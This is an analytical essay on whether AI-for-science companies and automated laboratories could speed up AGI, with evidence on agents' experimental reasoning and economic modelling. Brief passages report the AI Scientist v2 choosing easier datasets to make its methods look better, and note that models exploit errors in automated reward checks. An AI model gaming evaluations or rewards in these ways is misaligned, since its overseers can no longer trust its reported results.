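Leash Biosciences, a Salt Lake City company with an automated laboratory, introduced a set of virtual research environments called Minos in October 2026. An agent chooses an experiment, and Minos returns a result based on Leash's laboratory measurements, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a new laboratory experiment. *Leash Biosciences Raises $11M to Expand Automated Lab for AI Drug Discovery* (Pennic, 2026) reports that agents completed about 100,000 experimental campaigns in the first six weeks. Leading models reportedly kept pursuing unproductive lines of research and failed to change strategy when results contradicted their assumptions.

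Pennic's article gives no scores and doesn't name the models. Leash is also raising money to build training environments for AI scientists, so it benefits if today's models appear to need them. But a more detailed experiment found a similar weakness and partly explained it.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated organisms, each with 20 interacting genes and one hidden fault. An agent could raise, lower or block the activity of any gene and see how three visible traits changed. It then had to name the fault and propose a treatment. The genes had invented names, so the agent couldn't rely on what it had read about real ones.

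Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 medium-difficulty organisms to health, but Opus identified the fault in only 11 and Sonnet in seven. An agent can cure an organism without understanding it because changing one gene may compensate for a fault in another, much as aspirin brings down a fever without treating the infection. A cure without a diagnosis may be good enough for a company that only wants a treatment, but it is a poor basis for predicting when the treatment will fail.

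Lack of effort doesn't explain the wrong diagnoses, since sessions in which a model ran more experiments than usual were no more accurate than the rest. The available experiments could also identify the cause in 53 of the 60 organisms across all difficulty levels, but the agents weren't good at seeking out that evidence. Where a rival explanation could be ruled out, 24.1% of their experiments helped to do so, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. They still came across at least one decisive result before giving their diagnosis in 91% of these sessions, but were right in only 30% of those.

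To find out where the reasoning broke down, Gogleva and colleagues showed seven models the complete log of an earlier session. When the researchers also supplied two possible causes and what each predicted for every experiment, the models picked the right cause 88–100% of the time. When the models had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to 51–74%. So the models could find the decisive result and use it, but were poor at deriving what each hypothesis implied. In the chemist's case, this would mean being able to compare two diffraction patterns but not to predict which one would appear if the strontium had entered the crystal.

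The models also had trouble recognising uninformative results, correctly identifying only 30–53% of cases in which two causes predicted values closer together than the measurement error. In the other cases, they usually chose the cause whose prediction was closer to the result.

Agents that tested the true cause in both directions, by raising and lowering the same gene, diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that tested it in only one direction. If testing in both directions causes the improvement, telling agents to do so might remove much of the weakness. But agents that already suspected the right gene may have tested it more thoroughly.

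*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a related experiment, in which agents based on Claude still earned 77% of a benchmark's credit after researchers removed the evidence for the correct answers from the data. The agents often noticed that the evidence was missing, or even that it now supported the opposite conclusion, but kept their original answer. That is sometimes reasonable, since a biologist who knows a gene's function well shouldn't abandon that knowledge because of one odd dataset. The experiment also covered only a couple of dozen tasks. Still, an AI scientist that relies on what it remembers over what it has measured will be least useful where the literature is wrong.

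Better instructions can change at least the form of an agent's reasoning. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent asked only to plan its work moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence but never stated a belief and then updated it. When a protocol required the agent to state how likely each hypothesis was and revise that estimate after each result, it did. An agent may change its mind without writing this down, and a written revision may be wrong.

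The models are also improving. The research agency ARIA designed its virtual worlds to test whether AI could discover hidden rules by experimenting with fictitious instruments. In June 2026, ARIA reported that frontier models' success had risen sharply over the previous six months, though unevenly across models and subjects. More elaborate software around the models made almost no difference, which suggests that most of the gain came from the models themselves.

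### Running the whole cycle

Some AI systems have completed many rounds of experiments in a real laboratory. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein outside living cells, using a mixture of cell machinery and chemicals. The model proposed recipes, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. According to Scientific American, the system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures in two months. It reduced the cost of producing the protein by about 40% compared with an earlier result from the Stanford laboratory of Michael Jewett, who called this "a pretty big deal".

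The project suited an AI unusually well because it had a single number to reduce, a known list of ingredients, and a test that a machine could repeat thousands of times. GPT-5 didn't have to decide whether cheap protein was the right goal or explain why the best mixture worked. The project is strong evidence that a language model can direct a long search, which companies will pay for. But it required little of the causal reasoning that the agents in Gogleva and colleagues' experiment failed at.

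An earlier materials laboratory went wrong in interpreting its results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Radical AI's Gerbrand Ceder was a principal investigator. Robots mixed and heated powders, software analysed the X-ray patterns, and an algorithm suggested new recipes when a synthesis failed. The team reported that the laboratory made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

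*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. It judged that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the product was probably a known compound with disordered atoms. The predictions had assumed that different metals would occupy separate, regular positions in the crystal, but in the real material they often share positions at random. The automated analysis wasn't good enough to tell the two arrangements apart.

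The A-Lab's robots made real powders, and its cycle ran largely without people for more than two weeks, but the check on whether the product was the intended one failed. The lab predates today's AI agents, so it can't show whether a current model would make the same mistake. It shows, however, that a laboratory can automate every step of an experiment and still count the wrong product as a success.

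Newer agents run into the same kind of problem. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), two agents tried out the experimental set-up for 65.5 hours before the main study. They exposed more than a dozen cases in which a signal of success was misleading, such as a simulation that ended normally after a fatal input error. The trial was meant to find faults, so this count isn't a failure rate. One agent also lost 39.2 hours because nobody answered a dialog box about an account limit. The researchers then required agents to judge success by their actual output.

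Zitnik (2026) acknowledges in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". In biomedicine, unlike mathematics, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so an agent can't make up for poor choices by trying everything.

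### Judging one's own results

If the chemist's ceramic does conduct better, she still has to decide whether the improvement matters and whether her tests were fair. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested this kind of judgement in machine learning, where experiments run on computers and practical skill isn't an obstacle. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

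Two cases are a small sample, and authors may judge rivals to their own work harshly. But older systems also showed poor judgement about evidence. *The more you automate, the less you see* examined how two AI-scientist systems choose datasets to test their methods on. In 1,000 runs, Agent Laboratory chose from the first four datasets on the list more than 80% of the time, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly until it could see the best published scores, then strongly favoured easier datasets, which makes a method look better than it is.

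People often provide this judgement without getting much credit for it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a project in which AI did 95% of the work on a paper, by the team's estimate. Human researchers still selected the ideas and toned down overoptimistic claims, tasks that may be a small part of the labour but largely determine whether anyone should believe the paper.

All of this evidence is older than the strongest current models, and some of it is much older.

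| Skill | Main test | Newest model in the test | Evidence from newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical work | Hong and colleagues | Models from mid-2025 | No comparable trial known |
| Reading instruments | Xu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 (early 2026) | Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rarely misread results in *DrugTargetWorld*, an easier task |
| Changing one's mind | Gogleva and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | None known on the same task |
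| Running the cycle | OpenAI and Ginkgo | GPT-5 (August 2025) | No repeat known |
| Judging results | Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | None known for GPT-6 Astra |

GPT-6 Astra nearly tripled its predecessor's score on scientific work at a computer, so some of these weaknesses may already have shrunk. Practical skill seems least likely to have changed, because it depends on hands or robots as well as on the model. Apart from practical skill, the evidence suggests that as of mid-2026 AI could propose good candidates and run a well-defined search, but was unreliable at working out what an unexpected result meant and whether it mattered.

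### A route that needs only computers

AI developers can build better models without teaching them chemistry. Most machine learning experiments consist of changing how a model is trained and measuring the effect, and they run on computers. If AI can take over this work, each model could help build a better successor until one of them is AGI. AGI would then learn laboratory skills later, if it needs them at all.

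Two developers claimed progress along this route in September 2026. Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. On this index, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

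Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the figures are accurate, the acceleration they imply is smaller than it may seem. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the other 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). This treats the index as a share of working time, which it may not be. If 90% of the work were likewise automated, research would go ten times as fast. The remaining human tasks therefore matter more as automation advances.

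A developer can automate a great deal of research without starting an intelligence explosion, because a self-sustaining loop requires more than a one-off gain in speed. Suppose each generation of AI takes twice as much research as the last, while staff and computing power stay the same. If each generation makes research only 1.35 times as fast, the next one takes 2/1.35, or about 1.5, times as long to build, and progress slows. Each generation would have to double the speed of research to keep a steady pace. These numbers are invented, and developers have so far also kept up the pace by spending more.

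There is little sign yet that the loop sustains itself. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's report on OpenAI's announcement. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This rate of about 16 points a year is close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch had already measured.

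None of this rules out an acceleration that has only just begun. Developers spend months training and testing a model before they release it, so a faster pace of research in August might not appear in the scores until 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He may be right that it has started, but people still choose the questions and rescue many of the tasks, so the process doesn't yet run on its own.

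The route through computers also requires some experimental science. A machine-learning researcher has to work out what a hypothesis predicts, notice when a result is inconclusive and decide whether a comparison was fair. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at this kind of research. AI may therefore need much the same experimental judgement on either route, but it could practise on training runs, which give results sooner than a furnace or a cell culture does. Nobody has directly tested whether judgement learned in one science would transfer to another, such as chemistry.

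AI research does depend on physical science in one way, because it needs chips. But people already design and manufacture those, so AI can keep improving without first learning to run a chip factory.

### What the definition of AGI requires

Under the narrow definition, AGI need only do nearly all intellectual work, so practical laboratory skill may come after it. A chemist who can no longer use her hands can still plan experiments, direct an assistant and explain the results, and an AI could work with human technicians in the same way. The second premise then applies only to the intellectual side of experiments. The results from Gogleva and colleagues and from Kirgis and colleagues make it plausible there, although the weakness they found may be in research generally and have little to do with laboratories. An AI might also qualify as AGI while remaining a mediocre experimentalist in a few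 difficult fields, because the definition doesn't require all intellectual work and research scientists are a small part of the workforce.

On the wide definition, AI needs practical laboratory skill to count as AGI, provided that laboratory work is part of the physical work AGI must do. But it needn't be one of the last skills AI acquires. A robot in a powder laboratory repeats a few movements in a room set up for it, whereas a plumber works in a different house every day. Laboratories could be largely automated years before robots can replace plumbers, which AGI in this wider sense would also require.

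## How science companies could speed up AGI

Even if AI has to master experimental science before it becomes AGI, a science company brings AGI closer only if it gives whoever builds AGI something they could not have got as soon elsewhere. That could be training data from its experiments or materials for better chips. The company also competes with general AI developers for researchers and capital, which slows those developers unless they later gain people and techniques from it.

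### How an experiment becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning needs a score for everything the model tries. For ChatGPT, the scores came from a second model that had learned which of two answers people prefer. In the interview 机器之心 reports, Fedus says such scores mostly capture style and intent and are insensitive to whether an answer is correct. He says AI became so good at coding because a computer can run a program against tests, so the score depends on whether the code works and the model can learn to correct its own mistakes.

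Periodic wants its AI to learn from the results of materials experiments, much as other models learn from whether their code passes tests. Contrary Research quotes the company as building "a physical reward function" in which nature is the reinforcement-learning environment. An environment is whatever receives the model's action and returns a result, such as the board and rules for a chess program. Periodic's environment is a furnace and a set of instruments.

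Suppose the model has to predict the temperature at which a new compound becomes superconducting. With invented numbers, one round of training might go like this:

1. The model reads about related compounds, runs simulations and works through the problem four times. It predicts 40, 22, 35 and 60 kelvin.
2. A robot mixes the powders and heats them until they react.
3. X-ray diffraction confirms that the intended compound has formed. Another instrument finds that its electrical resistance disappears at 34 kelvin.
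4. Each prediction loses a point for every kelvin of error, so the scores are −6, −12, −1 and −26. Their average is −11.25.
5. Training makes the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely. The third attempt is 10.25 points above the average, so training reinforces it most. The fourth is 14.75 points below and is discouraged most.

Nobody has to judge the answers, and the model can't earn a good score by sounding convincing. Midha, Periodic's investor, writes that after the synthesis "you know definitively whether you were right". That is true only if the third step produces the intended compound. If the powders turn into a different compound, the measurement doesn't test the prediction. For example, if a recipe works 30% of the time and the laboratory scores every failed synthesis as a wrong answer, 70% of correct predictions get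 a bad score.

Failed syntheses are common. Market Business News' *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes* reports that small changes in the ingredients or the heating can produce unwanted compounds, and that researchers may need weeks to years to find a reliable recipe. The article describes a model from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that predicts which compounds will form as a mixture heats up. A laboratory could use such a model to tell whether a synthesis failed because of a bad recipe or a bad hypothesis. So far, the Berkeley model's developers have checked it against only four published experiments, all on compounds of barium, titanium and oxygen.

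The laboratory could avoid the problem by asking the model a different question, such as what will come out of the furnace if these powders are heated to 900 °C. Every run then has an answer, including the failures. But a person or a program still has to identify the product correctly, which is where the automated analysis at Berkeley's A-Lab went wrong. If the software mistakes a known, disordered compound for a new one, training will reward the model for making more compounds like it, and models tend to learn to exploit such errors.

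Some questions in materials science have no simple check. Advaith Sridhar co-founded Discovered Materials, a start-up that looks for new materials for chips. He told Fernholz, in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*, that problems in the field are harder to specify than mathematical ones, which end in a yes or no. His company had to recruit academics to define five problems, and offers prizes totaling $1 million for solving them. Before announcing the problems, it let agents built on leading models work on each for several days, but the agents made little progress.

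One of the academics, Felipe Jornada of Stanford, says the aim is to explain phenomena that researchers can already observe. A furnace and a voltmeter can show that a compound superconducts at 34 kelvin but not why. Experiments therefore provide a good reward for predictions and a much poorer one for explanations. That limits what agents can learn from them, because working out what an unexpected result means is one of the weakest points of current agents.

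### What published data leave out

Periodic needs its own laboratory because published results are noisy and incomplete and rarely include failures. The missing failures are a bigger problem than a simple shortage of data would be. If every published recipe for a compound uses temperatures between 800 and 1,000 °C, a model trained on those papers can't determine whether 700 °C fails or nobody has tried it. The model may also predict that almost any plausible recipe will succeed, because nearly every recipe in its training data did. A laboratory that records its failures can correct both problems, even with fairly few experiments.

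In a post quoted in Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*, Fedus mentions the data and the negative results, but says that "most importantly" the laboratories give AI scientists the tools to act. A laboratory could be valuable for that reason without making any model more general.

### How many results a laboratory can supply

If the laboratory never stops, Radical AI's 25 alloys a day come to 175 a week, or about 9,000 a year. This is fast for the field. SandboxAQ (2026), which sells AI models for chemistry and materials, says conventional laboratories test fewer than 100 candidate catalysts a week.

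Training on laboratory experiments is very slow compared with training on mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million scored attempts. A laboratory making 25 alloys a day would need more than 580 years to make that many. R1-Zero dates from January 2025, and the leading developers presumably use far more attempts now.

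This comparison understates what a laboratory can do, because one measurement can score many attempts, as in the superconductor example. R1-Zero's attempts covered at most 333,000 different questions. If a model made 16 predictions about each alloy, a single laboratory would need about 36 years to supply that many questions, and 36 laboratories could do it in one year. Leash reuses its stored measurements in this way, but this works only for experiments that somebody has already done. A model that is learning to choose experiments may pick one that nobody has tried, and then there is no result to score it with until a laboratory runs the experiment.

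Some experiments are also much quicker than making alloys. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 protein-making mixtures for GPT-5 in two months, a rate of about 216,000 a year. That is about two-thirds of the 333,000 questions used to train R1-Zero, although a model learns less from thousands of variations on one recipe than from the same number of unrelated problems.

A developer that wants a large quantity of data can simulate it. SandboxAQ (2026) has published AQCat25, a dataset of 13.5 million density functional theory calculations on catalysts, which took roughly 400,000 GPU-hours, or less than two GPU-minutes per calculation. Experiments can't produce data in that quantity, but they can show where the simulations are wrong. Earlier catalyst datasets often left out magnetism because it takes a lot of computation, which made them less accurate for iron, cobalt and nickel.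 A few dozen good measurements might have exposed this error, which a million more calculations with the same omission would have repeated. Nine thousand experimental results a year could therefore be very useful for correcting a model that has learned mostly from simulation.

### Periodic Neon

Periodic found that interpreting results, not just producing them, could be a bottleneck. Fedus says that soon after the company's first small laboratory was running, its scientists and engineers asked for help because they could not make sense of all the data. Periodic Neon, the company's diffraction model, addresses part of that problem. It could also help provide the check that the rest of the training depends on.

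Neon has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. 网易's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that Neon's base model is Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and that Neon is already connected to a materials laboratory. Periodic post-trained Kimi on data from its own experiments. Another article on the portal, 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), contrasts 1,300 chips with 100,000, which illustrates the appeal of starting from a model that someone else paid to train.

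Periodic says Neon outperforms GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. 机器之心 points out that only Periodic has reported this result. A company's own benchmark may unintentionally favour its own model. For example, if the test patterns come from the same instruments as the training data, Neon, unlike Astra, has had a chance to learn those instruments' quirks. It also matters whether Astra could use crystallography software, since general models are bad at calculating diffraction peaks unaided.

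The public outside tests don't settle the matter. *OPENXRD* (Vosoughi, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) compared 74 models on 217 questions about diffraction, with and without a short background passage. Those questions test whether a model understands crystallography, not whether it can read a messy pattern from a real sample. A better test of Neon would use unpublished patterns from a laboratory unconnected to Periodic, and would compare Neon with specialised software as well as general models.

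A comparison between Neon and Kimi would show whether the laboratory's data had improved the model at anything besides diffraction, which matters more for AGI than the comparison with Astra. No such gain is publicly known. Narrow training can also make a model worse at other things. Fedus himself says that a system becomes good at whatever its data and tasks train it to do. If he is right, training a model on furnace experiments will mostly improve its work on those experiments.

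### Whether the data reach general AI developers

So far, the clearest transfer has gone from a general developer to a science company, when Moonshot's model became the basis of Neon. Periodic has a strong commercial reason not to share its own data with general developers. Contrary Research describes that data as a growing advantage that competitors can't buy or scrape from the internet. The investors' case therefore depends on Periodic keeping its results private, but those results would have to reach OpenAI or Anthropic to speed up AGI.

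Some companies share their data. SandboxAQ released its AQCat25 dataset under a Creative Commons licence, so a developer of general-purpose AI could presumably train on it. SandboxAQ has also made its catalyst model available in Claude, through a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. A chemist can now ask Claude for a catalyst prediction in plain English, but SandboxAQ's model does the calculation, so the connection makes Claude more useful without adding to its own knowledge of chemistry.

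General developers may not need the science companies' data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general models that design proteins using only reasoning and code. In computational tests, OpenAI's latest models matched or outperformed specialised ones on most tasks, though they were clearly weaker at predicting a protein's complete structure. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five different targets, though specialised models helped with those designs by supplying sequences and selecting candidates. All of this is OpenAI's account of its own work. Still, a large developer made progress in a laboratory science by improving a general model, and it got its measurements by working with an outside company, Onava.

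Other companies are equipping their own laboratories. In July, ATLANT 3D (2026), a Danish maker of fabrication machines, announced an order from a "leading global AI hyperscaler" (a company with very large data centres) that is setting up a materials discovery laboratory. The laboratory is meant to work much like Periodic's, including feeding experimental data back to the AI, though the announcement is partly an advertisement and doesn't name the customer. Google DeepMind also plans a laboratory in the United Kingdom.

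These alternatives limit how much time the science companies could save. Periodic took about 16 months to get from its founding in May 2025 to Neon in September 2026. If a large developer discovered tomorrow that it couldn't reach AGI without experimental data, it could presumably get as far as Periodic has in about the same time. Buying the data, or the whole company, would therefore save it at most about 16 months. The developer would save less if it had already started on a laboratory, and nothing if its models could learn experimental judgement from ordinary machine-learning research. The limit would be higher for data that take years to collect, such as the effects of drugs on people. For materials, the likely saving seems much closer to zero than to 16 months.

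The delay would be fairly short, perhaps one to three years, because the data already exist. The parties would need to agree on a price, and the developer would then have to train a model on the data and test it.

### From a new material to a data centre

Science companies could also speed up AGI by improving the hardware that AI runs on. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could help improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and produces better training data. In the chip-technology loop, it helps design better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build factories that turn out more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays and the chip-production loop the longest.

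A company that makes new materials belongs mainly in the chip-technology loop, and heat is the most promising problem for it to work on. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* explains that AI chips lose most of their energy moving data between memory and the circuits that calculate. Chip makers would like to stack the two to shorten that distance, but the insulating layers in a chip trap heat, so a stack becomes too hot. An insulator that conducted heat well could make stacking practical. The company says stacking would reduce the energy needed to move each bit of data by a factor of 10 to 100.

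Making data movement 10 to 100 times more efficient would improve the chip as a whole by much less. Suppose moving data takes 60% of a chip's energy. If that part falls tenfold, the chip needs 40% + 6% = 46% of the energy it used before, so the same electricity supports about 2.2 times as much computation. A hundredfold improvement raises this only to about 2.5 times, because the calculations still use as much energy as before. If the computing power available to AI developers would otherwise double every year, a factor of 2.2 equals about 13 months of growth. This assumes that electricity limits developers, and ignores everything else they need.

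The gain would take years to arrive, because making new materials is now harder than finding candidates. All seven general models on Discovered Materials' benchmark found new materials that passed computational tests, averaging 1.3 to 4 per run. But only one candidate, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible synthesis route, and the company is still trying to make the materials in its laboratory.

Once somebody has made a sample of a material, a chip maker has to apply it in extremely thin layers, at high speed, without damaging anything around it. This can take years, even for a company that owns its factories and has already chosen the material. Intel announced in November 2003 that it had found materials to replace the silicon dioxide insulation in its transistors, and it began selling processors that contained them four years later, in November 2007.

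When Discovered Materials announced its funding in August 2026, Sridhar hoped to have a useful material by roughly the middle of 2027, and by November he thought it might take less time. If the company has one by mid-2027, then takes a year to develop a reliable recipe, four years to fit it into chip production and another year to make and install the chips, the material would reach data centres in 2033. AI might shorten some of these stages. Rock-Torcivia repeats a market-research firm's claim that AI could cut materials development from the usual 10 to 20 years to one or two in some cases, but the same firm put forward the 44% figure for AI-assisted discoveries, so its estimate deserves little weight. In the chip factory, better predictions can reduce the number of trials but not how long each one takes.

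A material that arrives in 2033 can't speed up an AGI that arrives in 2030. It would also come slightly too late if AGI arrived in October 2032, the Metaculus forecast, but it would have 17 years to help if AGI arrived in 2050, the expert panel's median date. So the hardware route matters mostly if AGI is late. A founder who expected AGI by 2030 and wanted to hasten it would be foolish to try to do so by making materials, though they might have other reasons to make them.

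The size of the effect also depends on how soon someone else would have found the same material. Chip makers have wanted better ways to remove heat for decades, and somebody will probably find a suitable insulator eventually. A company that finds it a year before anyone else would have can't bring AGI forward by more than a year, however good the material is.

Materials used outside the chip could arrive sooner. A new paste or plate that carries heat away from a finished processor requires no change to how the processor is made, so a data-centre operator might adopt it within one to three years. Periodic helps semiconductor companies with heat dissipation, though it hasn't published what the work involves. The gains would be small. If better cooling let chips do 5% more work, and computing power again doubled every year without it, the improvement would equal less than a month of growth.

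Superconductors and other energy materials would take longest. Researchers found the first copper-oxide superconductors in 1986. Forty years later, most power lines are still ordinary metal, partly because these superconductors are brittle ceramics that are hard to make into long wires. Even if Periodic found a much better superconductor next year, data centres might not benefit for another decade or two.

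These delays make it hard for materials to drive a self-sustaining acceleration. One cycle of the chip-technology loop would start with AI finding a material and end with better AI trained on the resulting chips. If that took six years, a software loop with a six-month cycle would complete twelve cycles in the same time. If the software loop works at all, it will have produced most of its acceleration before a new insulator reaches the first data centre.

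### Researchers and money

AI companies have already lost researchers to science companies. More than 20 researchers left Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to join Periodic within a few weeks, according to Exame's *Periodic Labs* (2025), a Brazilian account of the launch. Many gave up millions of dollars, and some reportedly gave up hundreds of millions. Periodic's early recruits include Alexandre Passos, who helped create OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, according to *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*. Observer reports that members of the founding team had worked on Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use a web browser.

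Some of these moves don't set back the general developers. Eric Toberer, another early recruit, was a materials scientist who had made discoveries in superconductivity. Matt Horton had created two of Microsoft's generative tools for materials science. Neither was building AGI before he joined Periodic, so their moves hardly slow it down. The moves by Passos and the people from Operator are more likely to do so.

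As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the general developers employ 5,000 researchers in total and lose 25, or 0.5% of them. If each of the 25 is worth ten average researchers, the developers lose 5% of their research capacity. If replacing that capacity takes a year and progress slows in proportion, they fall behind by about 18 days. This estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten for the delay to reach six months.

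OpenAI's recent history also suggests that large developers can absorb such losses. Fedus took over its post-training team in October 2024, after Barret Zoph left, and departed in March 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, despite having lost two heads of post-training in about six months. GPT-5 might have been better, or come out earlier, if they had stayed.

Researchers also move from AI for science to general AI. Fedus started at Google in 2016 as an intern on a science team, where he used neural networks to study how yeast cells divide. He then joined Google Brain, Google's general AI research group, and worked with Zoph and Noam Shazeer on the Switch Transformer. This mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network handles each piece of text, reached a trillion parameters. 机器之心 says it became an important reference for later open models. Fedus alone may have done more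 to advance general AI than the departures to Periodic have done to slow it.

Examples of researchers returning to large developers from the current start-ups are harder to find, partly because the companies are young. Zoph went back to OpenAI in January 2026, a little over a year after he left, but he had been at Thinking Machines, a general AI start-up. No comparable return from Periodic or Lila is publicly known. If one of them failed, many of its machine-learning researchers would probably return to the large developers.

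Rewards at Periodic are slower, more expensive and less reliable than in most reinforcement learning. The same is true of much other work that AGI would have to do. Someone who runs a sales campaign or a long research project also waits months for a result and can't be sure what caused it. A method for learning efficiently from a few thousand noisy experiments could help general models with all of this work, and it would be easier to pass on than the data because researchers would remember it when they changed jobs. This may be the most plausible way for a materials company to speed up AGI, but nobody has demonstrated such a method yet.

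The science companies' money matters less than their people. Periodic, Lila, Radical AI and Warp have together raised about $1.9 billion, counting the largest reported version of Periodic's latest round. OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion over four years on the Stargate data centres alone. At that rate, the science companies' money would cover less than six days of the programme. Some of it would never have gone to a general AI developer, because investors such as RTX want better alloys, and some flows back to the AI industry when the start-ups buy chips.

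### The routes compared

The table combines these estimates. "Size" means how far a route might move the date of AGI if it works, and most of the figures depend on the invented assumptions above. The figures can't simply be added, because some routes matter only if AGI comes late. On present evidence, the science companies will probably change the date of AGI only slightly in either direction, and the slowing comes before any speedup.

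| Route | Sign | Size | Delay | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental data for general models | Speeds AGI up, if general models need the data and can get them | 0 to 16 months for materials, probably near the bottom of the range | 1 to 3 years | Weak: Neon's result is self-reported and limited to diffraction |
| Cooling materials outside the chip | Speeds AGI up | Less than a month | 1 to 3 years | Weak: Periodic has customers but no published results |
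| New materials inside the chip | Speeds AGI up, but only if AGI is late | Up to about a year | About 6 years | Fair for the delay, which has a precedent at Intel; weak for the size |
| Superconductors and energy materials | Speeds AGI up, but only if AGI is very late | Unknown | 10 to 20 years | Weak: the material doesn't exist yet |
| Researchers and capital leaving general developers | Slows AGI down | Days to weeks | None | Good for the moves themselves; poor for their effect |
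| Staff and techniques returning | Speeds AGI up | Unknown, but could exceed the loss | 1 year or more | Anecdotal: no return from these start-ups is known |

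## Why cheap intelligence could make experiments scarce

The LessWrong post's third premise is that a laboratory that does nothing to bring AGI closer could still become far more valuable once AGI exists. This assumes that experiments complement intelligence, as cars complement petrol. When petrol gets cheaper, people drive more and want more cars. If AGI makes scientific thinking cheaper, researchers may likewise want more experiments and pay more for each one. But if that thinking can do the same job as experiments, it could reduce demand for them, as email did for stamps.

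### Combining thinking with experiments

Economists often use a formula called a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function to describe how two inputs combine. For scientific discovery, it looks like this:

Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)E^r]^(1/r)

Y is the output of discoveries, C is thinking, E is experiments, and a is the weight on thinking. The exponent r determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is below 1, adding more of one input soon stops helping, but if it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

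Suppose a is 0.5, and one unit of thinking and one unit of experiments (say, 10,000 of them) produce one unit of discoveries. AI then increases thinking to 100 units, and the number of experiments stays the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and discoveries rise to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 1.98 units. If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5 and discoveries rise to (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or 30.25 units.

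One more experiment adds discoveries at a rate of (1 − a)(Y/E)^(1 − r), which is 0.5 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5, this rises to 0.5 × 1.98² = 1.96, about 3.9 times the starting rate. The last column of the table gives the share of research income that would go to experiments if each input earned what its last unit adds.

| Elasticity | Output of discoveries | Value of one more experiment, in discoveries | Experiments' share of income |
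|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, for any elasticity | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 (3.9 times the start) | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 (10 times) | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 (5.5 times) | 9% |
| Infinite | 50.5 | 0.5 (no change) | 1% |

More thinking makes experiments more valuable whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2, but experiments limit progress only when it is 0.5. At 0.5, even infinite thinking would raise output only from 1.98 to 2, whereas a second laboratory of the same size would nearly double it, to 3.92. With an elasticity of 2, the second laboratory would add 8% to output, and another doubling of thinking would add 89%. High prices for laboratory time after AGI would therefore not prove that experiments were holding science back. Someone can also expect AGI to cause an explosion of discoveries without believing that laboratories will lose their value.

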